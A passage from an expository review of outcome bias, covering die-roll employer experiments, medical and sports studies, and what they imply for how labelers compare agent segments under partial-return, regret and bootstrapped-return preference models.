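They did, however, give too little weight to what they had believed beforehand. By the fitted equation, someone who was 80% confident that the chooser had been generous would drop to about 48% after a failure, whereas Bayes' rule gives 57%. Someone with good reasons to trust a decision maker may therefore lose that trust too easily after one bad result.

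### What people do when they can see the effort

Brownback and Kuhn tested the second half of the prediction in a game that paired an "employer" with a "worker", though the players saw only the names Blue and Green. The employer won $6 if a simulated six-sided die landed on a winning number. The employer started with one winning number, and the worker could buy the employer up to four more for 50 cents each. The employer saw exactly how many the worker had bought and could then fine the worker up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the fine. The computer formed new anonymous pairs in each of 13 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

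In the main version, 33 employers also saw the roll before choosing a fine. The roll gave them no further information about the worker's effort, because they already knew how many numbers the worker had bought. Each extra number reduced the fine by 36 cents on average, while a winning roll reduced it by 67 cents, almost as much as two extra numbers.

Other employers had to choose the fine before seeing the roll. They reduced it by 57 cents for each number bought, compared with 36 cents in the first group, which suggests that knowing about luck had distracted the first group from the workers' effort. However, the difference is not firmly established (p = 0.08, or 0.13 when Brownback and Kuhn allowed for the random assignment of whole sessions).

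The fines are also hard to defend as incentives. Workers who had bought fewer than four numbers responded to a fine by buying slightly more in the next round, about 0.12 of a number per dollar fined. But workers who had bought all four bought about 0.19 of a number fewer per dollar, so punishing fully diligent workers for a bad roll reduced their later effort.

Employers who lost might have acted out of disappointment or resentment at being poorer than the worker. To rule this out, Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll and less money than either player. These outsiders could pay 10 cents for each dollar they took from a worker. A win reduced their fines by 28 cents, compared with 20 cents for each number the worker bought, so they too gave luck more weight than an extra unit of effort.

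Brownback and Kuhn think luck changed people's beliefs about the worker's character. They showed 100 other people online one purchase and one roll, then asked them to guess how many numbers the worker bought on average over all 13 rounds. They paid a dollar for a guess within 0.1 of the true average. People guessed 0.16 higher after seeing a winning roll, although the roll had no bearing on the worker's other choices.

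This is good evidence of a mistaken inference, but that inference probably doesn't explain most of the fines. Each number bought in the round they saw raised people's guesses by 0.46, so a win affected the guesses about a third as much as buying one number did. A win affected the outsiders' fines 1.4 times as much as buying one number did. If the fines simply followed beliefs about how hard someone generally works, luck should have had about the same weight relative to effort in the fines as in the guesses.

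Gurdal and colleagues (2013) suggest that people treat an unfamiliar situation, where effort is visible, like more familiar ones where effort is hidden and a bad result really is a warning sign. This resembles Baron and Hershey's idea that people apply a useful rule too widely. If so, outcome bias is a by-product of a sensible habit, but it was still unfair to the workers who lost money because of a die roll.

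People also showed little interest in protecting themselves from the habit. In another version of the game, employers could choose whether to see the roll before setting the fine, though they would learn it at the end of the round anyway. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost 25 cents. Workers seemed to understand this better. When they controlled the information, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a win.

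A smaller study casts doubt on the inference explanation even when judges aren't told the odds. In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) gave 121 people a story about a social worker who did not report a child's broken arm to the authorities. The parents turned out to be abusive in one version and innocent in the other. The outcome affected ratings of the decision, but not through people's estimates of how likely abuse had been or their views on how sure a social worker should be before reporting parents. This is weaker evidence than the die rolls because readers could have drawn some other inference, for example that the social worker had not examined the child carefully.

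*The outcome effect* (Mertins, Salbador and Long, 2013), a review of research on performance evaluation, treats the practical problem as how to help evaluators use the relevant information in an outcome without misusing the rest. That is difficult if, as these experiments suggest, people give outcomes roughly the right weight when they can't see the choice but don't reduce that weight enough when they can.

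### What a labeler can and can't see

Someone labeling segments of agent behaviour is in a position between the participants in the two economic experiments. Like Brownback and Kuhn's employers, the labeler can usually see what the agent did, because the segment records it. But those employers also knew exactly how much each purchase improved their chances, while a labeler often doesn't know whether an action was a good idea.

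One reason outcomes are legitimate evidence is that the labeler may not know the odds. Suppose someone watching the driving game thinks it equally likely that vehicles entering the tunnel hit the sheep one time in three or one time in ten. If it is one in three, the tunnel averages 14 points and the road is better, at 20. If it is one in ten, and the two safe exits are equally likely, the tunnel averages about 37 and is the better choice. Seeing one vehicle hit the sheep should raise the probability of the one-in-three odds from 50% to 77%, while seeing one come out safely should lower it to 43%. A labeler who then prefers a vehicle that stayed on the road to one that hit the sheep is making a reasonable inference about the tunnel.

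The labeler may also not see everything the agent observed. A robot arm may respond to forces in its joints that don't show up on video, so a strange-looking movement that ends with the cup upright may have been a skilful correction. A clip lasting a second or two may not show the alternatives either. If the road is blocked just outside the picture, entering a tunnel could be the only sensible choice.

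Bronfman's argument covers labelers who can see everything but can't work out what follows from it. A novice watching two chess programs knows the rules and sees the whole board, but may not know whether giving up a rook was brilliant or foolish. If the program that gave up the rook loses soon afterwards, the novice has some evidence that the move was foolish.

The incentive argument adds little to this. The employer in the example couldn't observe care, so paid for results, but a labeler can see the agent's actions in the segment. If the labeler can't tell how good those actions were, the result is useful as evidence of their quality, which is the Bayesian argument.

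Labelers may therefore be right to give outcomes some weight, but the reason for doing so should weaken as they learn. A labeler who has watched hundreds of vehicles enter the tunnel, or who has read the odds in the instructions, has little left to learn from one more outcome. If labelers used outcomes only to learn from them, this labeler would give them much less weight than a beginner would.

Not knowing the odds also doesn't justify every preference for a lucky segment. When two vehicles enter the same tunnel from the same square, the good exit and the bad one are both evidence about the same choice, so they should change the labeler's opinion of both vehicles equally. To favour the lucky vehicle as the better decision-maker, the labeler would need a reason to think the vehicles differed in a way the recordings don't show, for instance that one of them could detect where the tunnel was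 about to lead.

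## What a comparison of two agent segments should report: results or choices

A labeler should pick the lucky vehicle over the unlucky one if labels are meant to record which drive went better, but should mark a tie if labels are meant to record which vehicle drove better. The click is the same in both cases, so the algorithm's designer has to decide in advance what the labels mean. In practice, the designer does this by choosing the score S that goes into the logistic formula.

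### Three ways to score a segment

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare three scores. Suppose that in a three-step segment the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, takes actions a₀, a₁ and a₂, and receives rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂. V(s) is the value of state s, as before. Q(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. On the square beside the tunnel, V is 20, because the road is the best option, and Q for entering the tunnel is 14.

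Partial return is the sum of the rewards received within the segment:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂

The change in expected return also takes account of where the segment began and ended:

change in expected return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + V(s₃) − V(s₀)

Regret is the expected reward lost because the actions fell short of the best available ones:

regret = [V(s₀) − Q(s₀, a₀)] + [V(s₁) − Q(s₁, a₁)] + [V(s₂) − Q(s₂, a₂)]

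Partial return and change in expected return score results, because they include the rewards the agent received. Regret scores choices by comparing each action with the best one available in the same state. Less regret is better, so it enters the logistic formula with a minus sign. Longer segments have more terms to sum.

The table applies the three scores to clips that last a single step and start on the square beside the tunnel.

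| What the vehicle did | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove one square along the road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entered the tunnel and came out one move from the marker | −1 | 28 | 6 |
| Entered the tunnel and came out four moves from the marker | −1 | 25 | 6 |
| Entered the tunnel and hit the sheep | −51 | −71 | 6 |

The luckiest vehicle and the one on the road tie on partial return, because the clip ends before the benefit of the good exit arrives. The luckiest vehicle is 28 points ahead on change in expected return. The vehicle on the road does better on regret than all three that entered the tunnel, and those three tie.

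The scores disagree less when the game involves no chance. In a game without tunnels, the change in expected return always equals the negative of the regret. If both vehicles also start on the same square and drive until the game ends, partial return gives the same preference probabilities as the other two.

According to *SP3O* (2026), most research still assumes partial return. The paper proposes a score between partial return and regret. This score partly accounts for what is likely to follow an action, but requires people to know less about how the environment works than regret does.

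### The objection to partial return

Knox and colleagues criticised partial return for two reasons. One concerns luck, and the other is that partial return leaves out how promising the agent's situation was at the start and end of the segment. In their example, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops just before the crash and the car's rewards add up to zero. Another car is about to crash but swerves, scrapes the wall and loses some reward. Partial return gives the first car the higher score, even though it is about to crash.

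Adding the last state's value and subtracting the first state's value solves this problem. Knox and colleagues therefore first defined regret as the change in expected return with its sign reversed. When chance plays no part, this version is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

Chance spoils that property. A good action can turn out badly and score worse than a poor action that turned out well, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. Knox and colleagues wanted good actions always to have zero regret, so they isolated the effect of chance on each step. A step yields a reward r and a new state s′. Its average yield is Q(s, a), so the effect of chance is r + V(s′) − Q(s, a). They added this to the first version of the step's regret:

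[V(s) − r − V(s′)] + [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)] = V(s) − Q(s, a)

The reward and the new state cancel, so the step's regret depends only on the state the agent was in and the action it took.

Knox and colleagues also argue that labels based on results can omit information the algorithm needs. In their example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. A labeler who always picks the segment with the higher partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Because the labels are the same either way, no algorithm could work out from them whether the agent should take the risk.

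A labeler who judges by regret would give different answers. They would prefer both risky segments, including the one that lost, to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe segment to both if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues connect this to the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes gives only their order, but choosing among gambles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. They add that the change in expected return has the same weakness when chance is involved.

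This argument assumes that labelers never make mistakes. If they err in the way the logistic formula predicts, we can infer the sizes of the rewards from how often they err. With a prize of 11, a labeler would pick the safe segment over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with a prize of 9, about once in 8,000. With enough labels, we could in principle distinguish the two cases. Knox and colleagues call it an undesirable crutch to rely on people erring in this specific way, which seems fair, since real mistakes also come from boredom and misread pictures.

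They prove that regret labels don't require this. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it was optimal, so labels for every possible pair of segments would reveal the best segments and, from them, the best actions in every state. Partial return also fails in some games with no randomness. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it changes a reward of −1 per move to +1, so a vehicle would maximize its reward by driving forever.

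The proof also depends on a demanding condition, that labelers can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise.

### Splitting a result into choice and luck

The change in expected return and regret differ only by luck. To see why, begin with the first step of the segment. The step yielded r₀ + V(s₁), and the agent started with V(s₀). Subtracting and adding Q(s₀, a₀) splits the difference into two parts:

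r₀ + V(s₁) − V(s₀) = −[V(s₀) − Q(s₀, a₀)] + [r₀ + V(s₁) − Q(s₀, a₀)]

The bracket with a minus sign in front is the step's regret. The other bracket is its luck term, the difference between what the step yielded and what that action yields on average in that state.

The other two steps have equations of the same form. When all three are added together, V(s₁) appears on the left once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does V(s₂). Both cancel, leaving r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + V(s₃) − V(s₀), which is the change in expected return. So for the whole segment:

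change in expected return = −regret + sum of the luck terms

Each luck term averages zero for a given state and action. The first, r₀ + V(s₁) − Q(s₀, a₀), does so because Q(s₀, a₀) is by definition the average of r₀ + V(s₁) over everything that could happen next.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck*, derive a similar equation for an agent's total reward. They treat chance as a second player, nature, that picks the next state after the agent acts, and they call the agent's contribution skill and nature's contribution luck. They allow any policy as the standard of comparison, so skill can be positive when an action beats that policy's average. If the standard is an optimal policy, skill is at most zero.

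A lottery shows the split with simple numbers. A ticket costs $2 and pays $100 with a probability of 1%, and the alternative is to keep the money. Keeping it changes nothing, so the starting state has a value of 0. Buying is worth 0.01 × 100 − 2 = −1 on average, so it has a regret of 1. The two possible results are:

- for the winner, +98 = −1 + 99
- for the loser, −2 = −1 − 1

The regret is the same in both cases. The luck terms average 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.

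If one dollar counts as one point in the logistic formula, a regret labeler prefers the person who kept the money to a ticket buyer 73% of the time, whether or not the ticket wins, and has no preference between a winning buyer and a losing one. A labeler who goes by the change in expected return almost always prefers the winner to the person who kept the money, and prefers that person to the loser 88% of the time.

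Luck averages zero, but comparing more segments doesn't remove it from the labels, because each label records only which segment was better and not by how much. In the tunnel, the luck terms are +34, +31 and −65, so a labeler who always picks the better result would favour the tunnel over the road two times out of three, even though the tunnel is 6 points worse on average. The lottery has the opposite problem. If the prize were $1,000, the ticket would be worth buying, but this labeler would still favour keeping the money in 99 comparisons out of 100.

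Backgammon players similarly split a result into luck and error. *Backgammon Articles* gives the example of a player whose position is worth +0.3. A good roll allows a move worth +0.5, but the player blunders and ends up with +0.4. The luck added 0.2 and the error lost 0.1, for an overall gain of 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as in the tunnel example, although the dice are rolled before the move and the tunnel exit is selected after the vehicle enters.

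Poker is harder to analyse in this way. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, set out to assess decisions directly because luck makes it hard to tell good players from bad ones by their results. They note that backgammon has an objectively best move in each position, but that games with hidden information, such as poker, generally don't. Labelers have a similar problem when they can't tell which action was best, because regret is measured against that action.

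### What an algorithm can learn from results

The main argument for labeling results is that the labels then show which outcomes are worth having. A labeler who judges by regret calls the winning and losing tickets a tie, so the label doesn't show that winning $100 is better than winning nothing. Comparing either buyer with someone who kept the money shows only that buying was a mistake.

This matters if circumstances change. Suppose the chance of winning rises from 1% to 5%. Buying the ticket now gains 0.05 × 100 − 2 = $3 on average, so the agent should buy it. An algorithm that had learned only to avoid tickets would still decline, while one that had learned the price and the prize could redo the calculation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that an algorithm can use scores for actions as rewards and still rank policies correctly, provided that the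 environment behaves as the labeler assumed. If it behaves differently, the same rewards can lead the agent to make bad choices.

However, the recalculation requires knowing how large the price and the prize are, and a ranking of results alone doesn't provide this, as the risky action example shows. Each kind of label therefore leaves out something useful. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own lottery example, an algorithm can learn from partial return that winning is better than losing, and from regret that buying a ticket is a mistake. They suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label and letting algorithms combine them, but leave this for future work.

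To collect both, researchers would need to ask different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote one for each score:

- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return
- "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for change in expected return
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret

Their neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", leaves labelers to decide for themselves what to judge.

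Knox and colleagues suspect that people can express either kind of preference, depending on their training and how the question is worded. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people naturally compare what happened with what could plausibly have happened instead, and so may prefer a decision with a lower payoff if it would have worked out well in most of the alternatives. Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment only partly fits this claim. Their students considered the alternative, since they rated the choice of a guaranteed prize lower when the rejected gamble would have paid more. But they also rated the same gamble higher when it won.

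### Labelers with mistaken beliefs

Judging a choice requires beliefs about what each option would lead to, and those beliefs may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy think this is a serious weakness of regret labels, because one reason for building AI systems is to get help with decisions that people can't make well themselves. They propose a score called the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + V̂(s₃)

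Here V̂(s₃) is the labeler's estimate of the reward to come after the last state. It doesn't have to be correct, and the algorithm infers it from the labels together with the rewards.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking a single step towards the left edge of a grid, away from the treasure, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The person prefers the first clip because they mistakenly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

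Suppose the algorithm is given that the left edge is a dead end, and assumes that the labeler knows this too and judges by regret. Then it can explain the label only if the labeler wants the robot at the left edge, so it assigns a large reward there. If it assumes instead that the labeler judges by the bootstrapped return, it can attribute the label to the labeler's high estimate V̂ for squares near the edge, discard that estimate, and keep the goal of reaching the treasure. Similarly, a chess fan may prefer clips in which a program captures the opponent's queen only because the fan thinks this will help the program win.

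Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if some reward function captures what the person wants, and if the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under these assumptions, if a combination of rewards and estimates fits all of the person's preferences, its rewards match the person's real goals.

Marklund and Van Roy also tested the idea with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for such a small grid, although they had made the task harder by removing segments that ended in the same place. The simulated people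 chose according to the bootstrapped return, so the experiment shows only that the method can work if real people choose this way too.

The method can also work when labelers choose in some other ways. If they choose by partial return, the algorithm can set every estimate to zero and still learn the right rewards. If they choose by regret, the result is reliable only when their beliefs about the environment are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) later adopted the bootstrapped return as its model of how people choose between segments.

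The bootstrapped return doesn't remove luck, though. If the labeler's estimates are accurate and both segments start in the same state, the bootstrapped return ranks them exactly as the change in expected return does, so a vehicle gets full credit for a lucky exit. Its advantage is that the labeler only has to judge how good the exit is, not how likely the vehicle was to reach it, though the algorithm then has to learn those odds from the agent's experience.

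### A weight for luck

Real labelers may fall somewhere between judging choices and judging results. A single number, λ, can illustrate this. It is the weight that a labeler gives to luck, and the formula is only an illustration, which doesn't come from any of these papers:

score = −regret + λ × (sum of the luck terms)

A labeler with λ = 0 judges only the decisions, and one with λ = 1 judges only the results, because the score then equals the change in expected return. A labeler who was asked to judge decisions has outcome bias if their λ is above zero. If they were asked which segment turned out better, a λ of 1 is correct.

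Even a small λ can reverse a label when the luck is extreme. The winning lottery ticket scores −1 + 99λ and keeping the money scores 0, so the ticket scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.01. The luckiest vehicle in the tunnel scores −6 + 34λ, which is higher than the score of the one on the road only once λ exceeds about 0.18. A labeler with a λ of 0.1 would therefore judge the vehicles correctly but still prefer the lottery winner to the person who kept the money.

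Comparing two segments that show the same choice with different results gives better evidence about λ than comparing two that show different choices. A labeler who prefers the road after seeing a vehicle hit the sheep may only have revised their estimate of Q, and therefore of regret. But two vehicles that entered the same tunnel from the same square have equal regret whatever the odds, so a consistent preference for the lucky one suggests that λ is above zero, unless the labeler suspects a hidden difference between them.

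A single number, λ, can't describe every way that outcomes affect people's judgments. It gives good and bad luck the same weight, but Baron and Hershey's students judged the choice of medical test about right after a success and much too harshly after a failure. It also can't explain why they marked people down for taking a certain prize and missing out on a larger one, because a certain prize involves no luck and the score for taking it is the same for every value of λ.

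## How large the effect is, and whether it survives expertise and stakes

Baron and Hershey's first experiment was too small to show how large the effect is. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues repeated part of it with 692 people. They preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data.

Each participant read one version of the bypass story online. Either the physician or the patient chose the operation, and it either succeeded or failed. Because participants saw only one outcome, they couldn't repeat an earlier rating from memory, as some of Baron and Hershey's students had done. Before rating the decision, participants had to say correctly who had made it, what percentage of patients die from the operation, and whether this operation had succeeded.

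On the scale from −3 to 3, ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.36 points when the physician had decided and 0.86 when the patient had. Baron and Hershey's students had also judged unlucky physicians more harshly than unlucky patients.

The gap was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians' decisions and 0.77 for patients'. The standard deviation here measures how much ratings vary among people who read the same version. If the ratings followed bell curves, a gap of 1.10 would mean that a randomly chosen reader of the successful version rates the physician higher than a randomly chosen reader of the failed version about 78% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

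Ratings of the physician's decision also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84), so some readers probably marked the decision down heavily while others hardly marked it down at all. The average rating after a failure was still slightly above zero, on the side of the scale that means the decision was correct.

When participants explained their ratings, 45 raised ethical concerns about the physician's decision, mostly that the patient should have made it. Of these, 29 had read that the operation failed and 16 that it succeeded, although the two groups were almost the same size. The patient's right to decide doesn't depend on how the operation goes. This difference gives some support to Baron and Hershey's idea that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision, and it may partly explain why the gap was larger for physicians.

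### Most participants thought the outcome should count

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether people should take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was above 4 in every version of the story. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey answered 1 or 2.

Nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but most of the online participants did not. The online participants may still have been wrong, but anyone who calls their ratings biased has to argue that outcomes shouldn't count, and can't just say they contradicted themselves.

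The 44 people who rejected the use of outcomes still showed the effect. Their average rating of the decision was 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a gap of 0.75 points, or 0.64 standard deviations. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations. The gap in points was about two thirds of that in the whole sample, so rejecting the use of outcomes may have reduced the bias a little, or the difference may be chance.

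The other participants' answers may also be somewhat misleading. They answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Having to report whether the operation succeeded could also have suggested that the researchers considered the outcome important, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge. And the phrase "the outcome" is slightly ambiguous. A participant who thought that a good physician considers possible outcomes could have answered "definitely yes" without meaning that luck should count.

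Asking about success beforehand may also have increased the gap in the ratings. The choice of story may have increased it too, because the study used only the bypass case and left out the original experiment's other medical decisions, some of which had shown no gap. The failed version was also ambiguous, because it said only that the operation "failed", which might mean that the man died or that he survived and was still in pain. The story gave no odds of surviving in pain, so a reader who imagined that outcome had some reason to wonder whether the physician had underestimated the risk of it.

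Neither this study nor the original included a group that read no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

### A test in which the unlucky physician had decided better

A larger survey avoids the ambiguous wording. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, more than 500 questions. One was the bypass story with a physician as the decision maker, and its failed version stated that the patient died.

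The two versions also stated different risks of dying from the operation, 8% in the successful version and 2% in the failed one. By the same calculation as before, surgery gives the man another 14.7 years on average at a 2% risk and 13.8 years at 8%. The physician whose patient died therefore made the better decision, and a judge who considered only the odds would rate that physician at least as highly as the other.

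Participants instead gave the lucky physician 1.66 and the unlucky one 0.88. About four weeks later, Toubia and colleagues showed the same people the same version again. The table compares all these results with the original ones.

| Study | Who decided | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
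| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first survey | Physician | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, repeat | Physician | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

The gap was roughly 0.6 standard deviations in the first survey and roughly 0.5 in the repeat. Nearly all of the drop came from slightly more lenient judgments by people who had read about the death.

The lower risk makes this a stricter test, though perhaps not by much. Each person saw only one of the two percentages, and 2% and 8% may both sound small on their own. The difference still rules out the explanation that the unlucky physician got lower ratings for taking a bigger risk.

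These effect sizes compare the effect of the outcome with ordinary disagreement between raters, not with the effect of a good or bad choice. This matters for labels because we can't tell from a gap of one standard deviation how much worse a lucky decision would have to be before people preferred the unlucky one. To find that out, researchers have to vary decision quality as well, as Brownback and Kuhn did when they let workers buy winning numbers.

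Toubia and colleagues collected their data to test whether a language model could imitate particular people. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, each person's answers to other questions and asked it to respond as that person would. The simulated people all approved of the operation, with no significant difference between the two outcomes, so a researcher who used them to study outcome bias would have concluded that it didn't exist. Their approval may have had more to do with trust in medicine than with resistance to outcome bias. In another question, 45% of the real participants but only 4% of the simulated ones refused a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them and protected against a flu that had a 10% chance of doing so.

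### Specialists reviewing medical care

Most people who rate a bypass decision in a survey know little about surgery, and nothing depends on their answers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, tested specialists on cases from their own field. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that the injury was permanent instead of temporary, or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate.

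Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. The severity of the injury had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 cases.

The researchers controlled the outcome, so nothing else in the written cases can explain the difference. But unlike Baron and Hershey, who told their readers the risk of death, they didn't tell the reviewers the odds of each injury. Reviewers might have reasonably inferred from a permanent injury that the patient went without oxygen for longer than the record showed, and this could explain some of the effect. A drop of 31 points seems a lot to attribute to such inferences, especially as the reviewers had the details of the care, but the experiment can't separate them from outcome bias.

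Experience may still help. In their review of later work, Aiyer and colleagues cite Liaw and colleagues (2019), who suggest that outcome bias in medical decisions is weaker among more senior people. They also cite Fan and colleagues (2021), who suggest that it is stronger when people's professional identity is more on their minds. So seniority and professional identity may have opposite effects, and "expertise" may be too broad a label for either.

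Results also influence what expert reviewers recommend to journals. Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave reviewers a fabricated manuscript in two versions, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers recommended the positive version for publication more often. However, they may have considered a positive finding more useful to readers without believing that the researchers had made better choices. This makes the study weaker evidence of outcome bias than the anaesthetists' ratings, which concerned the care itself.

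The effect also persists when money is at stake. In *Good decision vs. good results*, König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) studied people whose agents made risky investments for them. The investors' evaluations of their agents depended on the outcomes, even though the investors knew the agent's strategy and chance determined the results. The experiment isolates luck about as well as Brownback and Kuhn's die does. Like theirs, it leaves open whether people misjudged the agent's decision or just wanted to share their good fortune.

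### Basketball coaches after close games

Professional basketball coaches have strong reasons to judge their strategies well, and they get feedback every few days. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined whether NBA coaches overreact to narrow losses. A team that loses by 20 points has probably played badly, but a team that loses by one has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one, so knowing who won adds little to what the coach can learn from the score.

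*The Blame Game*, Price's Behavioral Scientist article about the study, reports that in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up for the next game after a close loss than after a close win. The likelihood of a change dropped abruptly between a one-point loss and a one-point win. Yet teams that lost by one and teams that won by one had almost the same win rate over the five games before and the five games after.

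Brigham Young University's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* describes a somewhat larger difference. Coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, whereas a 17% increase from a quarter would give only about 29%. The larger figure may come from a wider definition of "narrow", which would include some real differences in how well the teams played. The jump at one point is the better measure of the effect of luck.

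The economists also looked at free throws, the unobstructed shots awarded after certain fouls. Teams take about 25 per game and make about 75% of them, and a coach can do almost nothing about how accurate the opponents are on a given night. In a game in February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 and the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. The Pistons lost by six, but at the usual rate they would have scored about six points more and the Clippers four fewer.

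When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The extra accuracy is worth only about 2.5 points, which changes the winner in few games, so we should expect a small average effect if coaches react mainly to winning or losing. Betting markets did not predict which team would be luckier at the free-throw line, so this test isolates chance well.

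It is less clear that the coaches were making a mistake. According to the university's account, overreaction led to about one extra loss per team each season, but that figure comes from a model. Suppose a team has ten narrow losses in a season. Raising the chance of a new line-up from a quarter to a third after each of them would produce less than one extra change. That change would have to be very harmful or last a long time to lose the team a whole game, unless the estimate also includes the harm from keeping a poor line-up after a lucky win.

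A coach might also change the line-up without misjudging the team. Owners often fire losing coaches mid-season, so a coach who has just lost may want to show that they are doing something about it. In that case, high stakes would make coaches respond more to luck, and the outcome bias would be in the people judging the coach.

The pattern is well established. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) had found it among professional American football coaches in an earlier version of the paper. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League. They also report that the effect has weakened over time in some cases. Coaches may have learned from better statistics, but the weakening doesn't show what caused it.

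### Shots that hit the post

The cleanest natural experiment comes from football. When a shot hits the post or crossbar, a few centimetres can decide whether the ball bounces into the goal or back onto the pitch. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared what happened to players after each result.

In an article for The Conversation, the economists report that of about 13,000 such shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each goal with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch, so that the chances they compared were similarly difficult. Players who scored got much higher match ratings from sports journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match.

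The University of Technology Sydney (2019) quotes Page as saying that average performance did not differ significantly between players who scored after hitting the post and players who didn't. This is evidence against the possibility that better players are more likely to send the ball in off the inside of the post. The players who scored also didn't do better afterwards in a way that could explain their extra playing time.

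The journalists may have a defence, because a match rating may be meant to record what a player contributed, and a goal is a large contribution however it went in. Asking a labeler which segment is better is ambiguous in the same way. The coaches are harder to defend on these grounds, because choosing a team for the next match requires a prediction, and the way the previous shot bounced doesn't help with that. A coach could still have wanted to reward the scorer or please the fans.

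The benefit was especially large when the goal decided the match or the player was not yet established. Coaches know less about newer players, so it makes sense to give more weight to each piece of evidence about them. But a shot that goes in off the post is hardly better evidence than one that bounces out. The coaches seem to have applied a reasonable rule to an almost uninformative outcome, much as Baron and Hershey suggested people do.

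Kausel, Ventura and Rodríguez (2019) looked for outcome bias in the ratings of players in drawn matches that were settled by penalty shoot-outs. A shoot-out comes after the rest of the match, so winning it can't make a player's earlier passes any better. Luck is harder to separate from performance for the players who take the penalties, because scoring or missing depends partly on skill.

The article in The Conversation also reports that young researchers in the Netherlands who only just qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed out, though they hadn't published more in the years after the award. Later committees may have treated the grant as a sign of quality. But the grant also gave the winners money and time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck on other people's judgments nearly as well as the goalpost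 comparison does.

### Recent studies of ratings and dismissals

*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches gave sharply lower ratings after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The ratings bear more directly on how people judge decisions than line-up changes do, because the coaches were explicitly assessing individual players.

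Ferguson also found that ratings were more prone to outcome bias when the coaches relied on less complete objective measures of performance. Relying on results is reasonable when performance is hard to measure, but a narrow win or loss is very poor evidence. The finding suggests that a labeler might also rely more on how a segment ends when the quality of the agent's actions is hard to see.

Van Ours (2026), in *Outcome bias in managerial decisions*, examined mid-season manager changes in the top football divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2017/18 to 2024/25. Van Ours separated performance from luck by using expected goals (the sum of each shot's probability of scoring) and the number of points that bookmakers' odds implied a team should win. Clubs tended to dismiss managers after poor results even when the team had been playing well by these measures.

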